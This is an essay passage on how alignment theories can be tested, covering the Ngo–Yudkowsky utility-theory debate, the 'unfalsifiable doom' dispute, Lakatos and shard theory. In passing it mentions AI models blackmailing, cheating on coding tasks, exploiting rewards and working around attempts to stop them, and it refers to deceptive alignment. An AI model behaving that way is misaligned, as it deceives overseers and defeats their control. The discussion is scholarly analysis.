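In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky's warnings about AI relied too heavily on utility theory. Ngo argued that deep learning had been a surprise, and that the chance of another such surprise should make Yudkowsky less confident that his abstractions would describe advanced AI. Yudkowsky suggested that this was "merely subsumed by all of my previous careful qualifiers" about a possible miracle.

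Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely he thought a miracle was to save humanity. Yudkowsky said less than 10%, largely because people were too unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo then felt less sure how much they disagreed about how AI would think. But Yudkowsky noted that his model still ruled out something that Ngo's allowed. Both had left room for surprises, so the relevant question was how much room each had left.

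Ngo then asked what people had successfully predicted with utility theory. Yudkowsky first offered the Apollo programme, since humans had gone to the moon even though evolution had shaped them to run around the savanna. When Ngo again asked for predictions, Yudkowsky said that the theory rarely produces new ones, because people have already reached the same conclusions for shallower reasons. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy orgasms, but this impresses nobody because everybody already knew it. He also offered the everyday prediction that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops him from making it.

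Ngo thought that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that testing its predictions is almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places. Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction of probability theory, and Ngo mentioned applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that he could then cite every optimization algorithm that uses expected utility. He considered this too easy, and not very relevant to whether such calculations appear inside advanced AI.

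He was right about the relevance. A reader later suggested counting RL's successes as predictions of utility theory, since RL algorithms estimate expected reward. These successes show that engineers can build things with the theory, but a network trained by such an algorithm might still choose its actions in some other way.

In the comments, Yudkowsky distinguished theories like Newton's, which might be false, from mathematical tools like probability. He thought Ngo should ask how we know that a real system comes close to utility theory, instead of asking whether the theory was powerful. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the concept was precise enough to apply outside simple artificial cases. Fluid dynamics isn't a theory of the economy just because money flows and an economy can be turbulent. He wanted advance predictions because they help separate precise concepts from suggestive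 metaphors. Yudkowsky might be right to trust his own intuitions, but outsiders who couldn't inspect them needed other evidence.

A successful prediction is one of the best ways to answer Yudkowsky's question. Wentworth proposed a prediction about bacteria. Many bacteria can turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, but doing both at once can waste energy. Wentworth predicted that they will suppress one of the two reactions, depending on which substance is more abundant. More generally, biologists should be able to give every substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

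Suppose a cell keeps turning A into B, B into C and C into A, using a unit of energy at each step. If a unit of energy is worth $e$, and the letters stand for the substances' values, then

$$B \geq A + e, \qquad C \geq B + e, \qquad A \geq C + e$$

Adding these inequalities gives $0 \geq 3e$, which is impossible if energy has any value. The bacterium is like someone who pays a penny for each trade and ends up with the fruit they started with.

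Wentworth expected some exceptions, but predicted that biologists who investigated one would find the cell doing something useful that they hadn't understood. If they found nothing useful, he would count it as "a very big strike" against the theory. Ngo welcomed the example and wanted more like it.

Astronomers once used a similar fallback. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they looked for an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, so they predicted another planet, Vulcan, and searched for decades without finding it. The fallback was fair because they knew roughly what they were looking for. Wentworth's is a little too loose, since an imaginative biologist can think of a use for almost any reaction. Cells run some cycles that seem wasteful, and biologists explain some of them as ways to produce heat or respond quickly. He could tighten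 the prediction by specifying beforehand which uses would count and how to test for them. Even if the prediction held, the evidence would come from bacteria, which natural selection has shaped for billions of years, and someone would have to argue separately that training has a similar effect on AI.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a harsher version of Ngo's complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

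Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that evidence from existing systems could support, not for an example of a murderous superintelligence. They call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that a model's friendliness shows little about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

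The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody selected the colleague from millions of candidates for her ability to seem generous. But it shows that Yudkowsky and Soares need more than the possibility of hidden motives.

They had offered six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence. For example, one model resorted to blackmail, another often cheated on coding tasks, and a third called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, so they fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. This is a good point against the word "alien", but a theory of human drives also rules out little if it covers both Hitler and the colleague with the cookies.

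Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory is untestable, and that it "would most naturally predict" that we'd catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens. These complaints are hard to combine, because a theory that makes that prediction can be tested. Barnett and colleagues may have two versions in mind, a bold one on which today's models should already be plotting, and a cautious one on which dangerous behaviour appears only when a system is strong enough to succeed. Evidence against the bold version doesn't refute the cautious one, but people who hold the cautious version shouldn't claim today's misbehaviour as strong support.

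One reader of the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the behaviour they describe may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way to deceive the people training a model, a superhuman model might think of it too. This is a reason to worry before anything has gone wrong. But a deduction is only as reliable as its premises, and researchers can already investigate premises about what training does to a model.

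Another reply concerned evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that training produces unexpected preferences. Barnett and colleagues had objected that evolution can change only the genome, while gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, adjusts every connection. The reader answered that developers choose a fairly simple loss function and a rule for updating the weights, both of which would easily fit into DNA. They don't choose the individual adjustments. This weakens the objection considerably, since the ability to change every connection gives developers little control if they don't know which changes they want.

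Some people credit Yudkowsky's institute with predicting that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards, but a commenter pointed out that RL researchers had seen this before the institute existed. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The institute correctly predicted more of this behaviour, but that doesn't give its wider theory much support over other theories.

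A prediction can only help us choose between two theories if they differ on it. Suppose Anna and Paul are watching a kitchen fire. Both expect the curtains to catch, but Anna thinks the house will burn down and Paul thinks the sprinklers will save it. The burning curtains don't favour either view, and if Paul calls Anna's view unfalsifiable for this reason, the same objection applies to his own. They should discuss whether the sprinklers will work, since that is where they disagree.

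Barnett and colleagues see the ordinary process of releasing a system, noticing faults and fixing them as a safeguard, and they credit it with making language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fixes that work on weak systems to fail on one that is strong enough to resist. Both sides could predict how well a fix will last. For example, they could predict whether training that stops one model from cheating will also keep a much more capable successor honest on harder tasks. Pessimists should become somewhat less worried if such fixes keep lasting, and optimists should become more worried if each large jump in ability undoes them.

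Pessimists and optimists would need to write their predictions down beforehand. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a pessimist could point to the models' persistence, and an optimist could say that the company had found a fault it could now fix.

### Predictions without dates

Yudkowsky has defended his approach by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. This is often true. We know that an ice cube dropped into hot tea will melt, though we can't predict its shape after ten seconds. Similarly, thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines but doesn't predict when a particular machine will stop.

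But Anna has seen plenty of ice melt, and her theory also makes predictions about the middle, such as that the tea will get cooler. Nobody has seen a superintelligence. Anyone who predicts what one will do must rely on a theory tested on other things and give reasons to think it applies. Yudkowsky partly conceded this to Ngo. He said that if the question were like thermodynamics, he would just say the machine was impossible, and they wouldn't be having the debate.

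His defence justifies leaving out a date, but not leaving out a condition. His prediction about the man and the regulation has no date, but it would be wrong if people usually gave up when a regulation blocked their income. A claim about AI can have the same form, such as "If developers reward only finished tasks, models will start to work around attempts to stop them." Researchers can test this on today's models, and either result would be informative. They would still have to argue that the result applies to much more capable systems.

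### What does settle a disagreement

Sometimes a subsumption claim comes with a proof that the rival's central claim is impossible. Suppose an inventor says that her machine turns 70% of its heat into work, at temperatures where the Carnot limit for heat engines is 62.5%. If a physicist shows that the machine is a heat engine, the inventor must withdraw her claim or find another source of energy.

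This argument succeeds where Paul's failed because the Carnot limit applies to every heat engine, whereas not every utility maximizer resists being switched off. The argument also depends on the machine being a heat engine. When a commenter on Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion wrote that no engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, another reader corrected this to "heat engine". The Carnot limit doesn't apply to electric motors, which can turn more than 90% of their energy into work.

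Accepting a subsumption claim can also commit people to a prediction they used to deny. Suppose a developer fears that RL will teach her model to flatter users, and she expects to avoid this by filtering its answers by reward instead. If she accepts Korbak and colleagues' result that such a filter can have the same target as RL with a KL penalty, she has to change her prediction, and she should probably fix the reward.

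When one framework is a limiting case of another, people can look for errors in the narrower framework at the edge of its domain. Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, where gravity is strongest, so Newton's theory should be least accurate there. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can account for, or about one degree every 8,400 years. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity, which has Newton's theory as a limiting case, accounts for the difference almost exactly. Astronomers kept using Newton's equations for most purposes, but they no longer had any reason to look for Vulcan, a planet that had been proposed to explain the difference.

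## What subsumption claims do to research

A subsumption claim can change what people work on as well as what they believe. Once Einstein had explained Mercury's orbit, astronomers could stop searching for Vulcan and test his other predictions, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun. But a subsumption claim can also discourage work that should have continued.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

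The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging a whole series of theories by what it leads to over time. He called such a series a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and an outer layer of assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. For Newton's followers, the law of gravity was in the core and the list of known planets was in the outer layer.

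Changing the outer layer can rescue any theory, so Lakatos asked what each change adds. In his imaginary example, a planet strays from its predicted path, and a Newtonian suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. If telescopes find nothing, he suggests that a dust cloud is hiding the unseen planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. Each rescue gives astronomers something new to look for. A programme is *progressive* if its new versions keep making new predictions and some of them occasionally come true. It is *degenerating* if its supporters only explain results after other people have found them.

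Lakatos applied this standard to a subsumption claim. Followers of Descartes believed that bodies move only when something pushes them, while Newton's gravity seemed to act across empty space. Some of Descartes's followers reinterpreted gravity as the effect of hidden pushes. Lakatos would have welcomed this if it had led to new facts, but it didn't, and he called such a reinterpretation "a mere linguistic exercise".

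According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Mercury's odd orbit was a problem for Lakatos's rule because astronomers had known about it for decades, so explaining it didn't count as predicting something new. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts if no rival theory predicts it and nobody designed the theory to explain it. This matters for theories of human values because most of the facts they explain are already familiar. For example, shard theory gets no credit for explaining why people want pastry near a bakery if its inventors had such cases in mind when they designed it.

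### Judging a field with few experiments

Some programmes take a long time to succeed. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number, taking hydrogen as 1. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and many chemists eventually gave up on the idea. In the twentieth century, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly 3 to 1, which gives an average of 35.5. Lakatos concluded that people should treat young programmes leniently.

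Lakatos also had a test for programmes that make no predictions about the world, which suits the more theoretical parts of alignment. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how evidence partly confirms scientific theories, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called such work degenerating when researchers solve only problems less interesting than the one they started with, especially if they created those problems themselves.

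We can ask whether a young theory about AI has helped answer a question that people already cared about, and whether its supporters can describe an experiment that would distinguish it from its rivals. They may not yet have the money or the models to run the experiment, but it is a bad sign if they still can't describe one after several years.

Such verdicts can be badly wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in intelligence test scores were degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next, a rise that genetic differences couldn't explain.

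The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that if funders act on a verdict of "degenerating", they may end a programme that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on it, the verdict makes no difference. Lakatos answered that he was offering appraisals, not advice, and that people could continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma as unresolved. A funder can partly avoid it by giving a doubtful programme less money instead of none.

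### "Everyone already knew this"

In March 2024, Ngo complained that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly reframed the default view among machine learning researchers that a neural network is just a set of heuristics.

Ngo also described a version he would find useful, in which simple heuristics combine into larger parts of the mind, which become more goal-directed higher up the hierarchy. He traced this idea to Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He thought shard theorists were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational utility maximizer that they had neglected the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from shards. Another participant agreed that the theory had a gap in the middle. It starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but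 says little about how such rules develop into such shards.

Turner replied that he had written about this question, though only once in detail. He had more to say about shard theory, but "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. People had told him that everyone already knew this, or that they had invented it long ago, but they didn't seem to him to understand it. He also felt he was failing to communicate many of his intuitions, and theory had come to seem less important when he hadn't even confirmed that real systems develop several shards. He stopped posting much and turned to experiments.

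This is direct testimony that subsumption claims can discourage a researcher. But discouragement was only one of Turner's three reasons, and Lakatos would have approved of the last. The experiments with the cheese-seeking network gave Turner some of the evidence he had wanted and led him and his colleagues to a method for steering language models by changing their internal activity. The subsumption claims may therefore have slowed the theory's development while pushing him towards more useful work. Ngo's complaint didn't cause any of this, since Turner was describing earlier events.

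People can check a claim that everyone already knew a result. Turner had understood the default view to be that networks are collections of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory describes how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence. Someone who held the default view could answer that a heuristic might also track the position of the cheese, so we would need a prediction from before the experiment to know what they had expected. Turner's team invited readers to record their predictions before it published the maze results, especially readers who might later want to say they had known.

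### Whether utility maximizers set the field back

Shard theorists weren't alone in feeling that another framework had received too much attention. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod suspected that the focus on utility maximizers had been a mistake that set alignment research back. DragonGod defined a strongly coherent agent as one that chooses its actions to maximize a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals aren't like this. Many mammals seem to value play and friendship for their own sake, although evolution favoured these only because they helped the animals' ancestors survive and reproduce. DragonGod therefore expected most research on strongly coherent agents, such as work on decision theory, to be useless for aligning real systems.

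The essay is openly speculative, and its historical claim has little support. When a commenter asked for examples of arguments that depend on strong coherence, DragonGod named deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, and some general dangers of utility maximizers. The commenter then asked for links to particular arguments, and DragonGod said replying took too much effort. Even a good list would only show what people had worked on. To show that the focus set the field back, someone would have to argue that the same people would otherwise have done something better.

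Another commenter pointed out that even if training never produces a strongly coherent agent, less coherent agents might build one. These agents could put a mind inside a program that repeatedly prompts it for plans and scores them by a fixed goal. DragonGod answered that the only way people know to make sophisticated systems is to search for them, as training does, and that this search doesn't produce utility maximizers. The commenter replied that future AIs might find a way to build them. If that is possible, research on utility maximizers could be worth doing even if DragonGod is right about every existing system.

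A third commenter thought several of the disputed claims could be true together. Capable AI may pursue goals, those goals may be shards, and the shards may learn not to interfere with each other, all without the agent wanting to become a utility maximizer in every situation. DragonGod liked this answer but wasn't sure "goal-directed" was the right term for such an agent.

The most useful part of the essay may be its list of requests. DragonGod asked which training environments favour coherence, and asked for demonstrations of systems becoming more coherent as developers scale them up. Mazeika and colleagues later found that larger language models rank outcomes more consistently, which fits the view DragonGod doubted. Zhou and Ackerman found that models don't write better essays for the causes they rank highest, which fits DragonGod's view better. Both teams could do this research without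 settling which framework includes the other.

### Translations that led to new methods

Some subsumption claims have helped people find new things to try. Korbak and colleagues described fine-tuning as bringing a model's output distribution closer to a target, which raises the question of how to measure the distance. In 2023, Korbak, Dongyoung Go and others developed a training method that can use many measures, including the one that RL with a KL penalty minimizes. No measure was best for every purpose, but one that treats the model and the target symmetrically often did much better than the one used in earlier work on matching distributions.

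The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty was useful in another way. Solving it for the rewards of two texts, $x$ and $y$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$r(x) - r(y) = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)$$

In the earlier example with three texts and $\beta = 1$, training raised text C's probability from 0.2 to 0.53 and lowered text A's from 0.5 to 0.18. The equation gives a difference of about 2, which matches the difference between their rewards. Developers can therefore replace rewards with probabilities. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to derive DPO, the method that Swamy and colleagues later used in their summarization experiments.

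This is progress by Lakatos's standard, because the translation led to methods that could have failed but worked. The Bayesian interpretation deserves only part of the credit, since the formula predates it and someone could have derived DPO from the formula without thinking of the original model as a prior.

### From shards to coalitions

Ngo started to answer his own question about shards some months before he complained that others were neglecting it. In *Value systematization* (2023), he suggested that an agent may learn to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. On this view, subsumption could happen inside a mind. Suppose Anna values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian and decides that honesty matters only because it usually makes people happier. She may then start lying whenever a lie would do more good.

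Ngo worried that an AI that values curiosity, new tools and stockpiles of resources might similarly come to value power in general. He therefore distrusted arguments that AI is safe because it will have many shards, since a few of them could leave the others with almost no influence. He expected a preference for keeping existing values to work against this, and he called the idea speculative.

A commenter said he had already sketched a nearly identical model, which sounds like the remarks that discouraged Turner. But he also explained why he had given it up. An agent that cares about three things has no reason to stop caring about them when it discovers a simple idea that covers all three. It would use the idea only as a shortcut in planning. He thought humans drift towards broader values because they forget which values they started with.

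Ngo answered that narrow values are often too vague to keep unchanged. Someone who hates lying may not know whether a misleading silence counts as lying. A broader value can settle the question, but it also changes what they mean by honesty.

If forgetting causes values to shift, an AI that keeps a reliable record of its original values should hold on to them. If Ngo is right, its values should still shift, mostly in cases where the old ones gave no clear answer. Researchers could test this by training models on rules that sometimes conflict, giving some of them a permanent record of the rules, and comparing how they handle unclear cases later. The commenter's claim to have had the idea first was helpful because he included an objection that Ngo could answer.

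In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo asked what might stop values from becoming ever simpler. He imagined an agent's goals as a coalition whose members bargain with each other and with a drive towards simplicity. He hoped to show that an AI devoted to one trivial goal, such as filling the universe with a certain molecular shape, is a special case that arises when this bargaining breaks down. He admitted that the idea was speculative and vague, and listed mathematical problems that someone would have to solve first.

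Ngo continued this work in 2025, after leaving OpenAI. He accepted that active inference, a theory related to Friston's free energy principle, includes expected utility maximization as a special case. But he argued that the narrower theory could still add an account of how agents with different goals compete and bargain, which he wanted to apply to goals within a single agent.

In one of Ngo's examples, Anna and Paul each want as much cake as possible and agree to act as one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their shares. If Anna's weight is higher, she gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same. Ngo thought this left no room for fairness, so he proposed that they agree on a procedure instead, such as one person cutting the cake and the other choosing a piece.

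A commenter defended the weighted sum. Suppose Anna and Paul can together afford six cakes a day at the normal price, and each day a coin toss decides which of them gets cakes at half price. If they split the money equally, each averages 4.5 cakes a day. If they spend it all on cakes for whoever has the discount, each averages 6. Ngo agreed with the reasoning, but replied that such a deal encourages people to misreport their costs, and that someone who learns she'll get no more cake has a reason to break it. The weighted sum works well if Anna and Paul can trust each other, so the dispute is partly about how far the goals inside one agent can trust each other.

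By 2026, this line of work had produced definitions, examples and open problems, but no confirmed predictions about AI systems. The lack of predictions isn't much of an objection after three years, given how long Prout's idea took. The work would start to look like Carnap's if people solved many puzzles about bargaining and never returned to how a trained network's goals change. It is also unclear how much of this work we owe to shard theory. *Hierarchical Agency* separately calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of smaller agents, and Minsky had similar ideas decades earlier, so somebody might have asked Ngo's question anyway.

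### Several methods or one

If a field needs several frameworks, absorbing one into another could do harm even when the translation is correct. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued for variety in 2021 by comparing alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Nobody can collect data on the disease or try drugs on patients, so the usual methods of science and engineering lose many of their guarantees. He concluded that researchers should borrow ways of producing knowledge from wherever they can.

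Shimi's best examples come from theoretical computer science. Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops tracking what people want once they optimize it hard enough. For example, a runner who tries to put on her running shoes as often as possible may spend the day tying laces instead of running. Some people doubt that the law applies to human values, because these keep changing and so provide no fixed target. Shimi answered, as a computer scientist might, that if a fixed target is already hard to hit, a moving one should be at least as hard.

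This is itself an argument from a special case. A fixed target is a moving target whose speed is zero, so any method that could hit every moving target could also hit every fixed one. Shimi acknowledged that people dispute whether changing values make the problem harder. With his method, they can see what to argue about, which they might have missed if everyone had insisted on experiments.

A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* gave another reason for variety. One agent follows the rule "maximize expected utility", while another maximizes a utility function that scores how well it follows certain moral rules. We can describe both agents in terms of either rules or utility functions. But a designer who thinks only about utility functions may never come up with the second agent, even if it would be easier to make safe.

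The case for a shared language and method is also strong. According to Lakatos, Thomas Kuhn believed that a science starts to progress when its members stop criticizing its foundations and commit to them. Newton developed his model of the planets in steps that each used the one before. He first worked out the motion of one planet around a fixed Sun, then let both move, then added more planets, and later accounted for their size and spin. Researchers who disagree about basic concepts can't easily build on each other's results.

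Translation also takes time. If eight groups use different frameworks, they need 28 translations to connect every pair, but only eight if each group translates its work into a common language. A common language would help people notice when two groups have had the same idea. Habryka's doubts about how complexity research makes progress reflect a similar concern.

Shimi's argument is weaker now than when he made it, because researchers can test many more claims on AI systems that plan and act. It still applies to systems much more capable than any that exist. For claims about current systems, researchers can keep their different concepts and still get most of the benefits of a common method by agreeing on tests. For example, Byrnes and Wyeth don't need the same theory of learning to see whether a frozen transformer reaches a chess rating of 3500. Lakatos also wanted research programmes to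 compete, because he thought criticism usually achieves most when a rival programme offers something better.

### What a better study would look like

The evidence on how subsumption claims affect research consists of testimony and case history. Turner's reply is one person's memory of why he changed direction. Ngo's work shows that new questions can follow a dispute over frameworks, but nobody knows what he would have done without that dispute.

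Weak ideas are often easy to absorb into an older framework because they add little to it. If people abandon an idea after hearing that everyone already knew it, they may have done so because the idea was weak, not because of the remark. People also leave a topic because they are tired, change jobs or find something more promising. We are more likely to hear from researchers who stayed and published than from those who gave up quietly.

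A better study could start with several hundred research proposals from online forums and workshops. Experts would rate each proposal without seeing its author or any replies. Other readers would sort the early replies by whether they only call the proposal a special case of something else, add a test or an open question, or make some other criticism. The researchers could then count the follow-up work and confirmed predictions after two years, comparing proposals with similar ratings, topics and authors.

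An experiment would be more convincing than an observational comparison, which hidden differences in proposal quality could still distort. Workshop organizers could randomly assign some reviewers to explain how a proposal relates to existing frameworks, and the rest to also describe an observation that could distinguish the proposal from those frameworks. If 40% of authors continued their projects after the first kind of review and 60% after the second, about 100 proposals in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

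The organizers would also have to check which projects continued. A review that persuades someone to drop a bad idea saves them time, so independent judges should rate the results without knowing which kind of review each author received.
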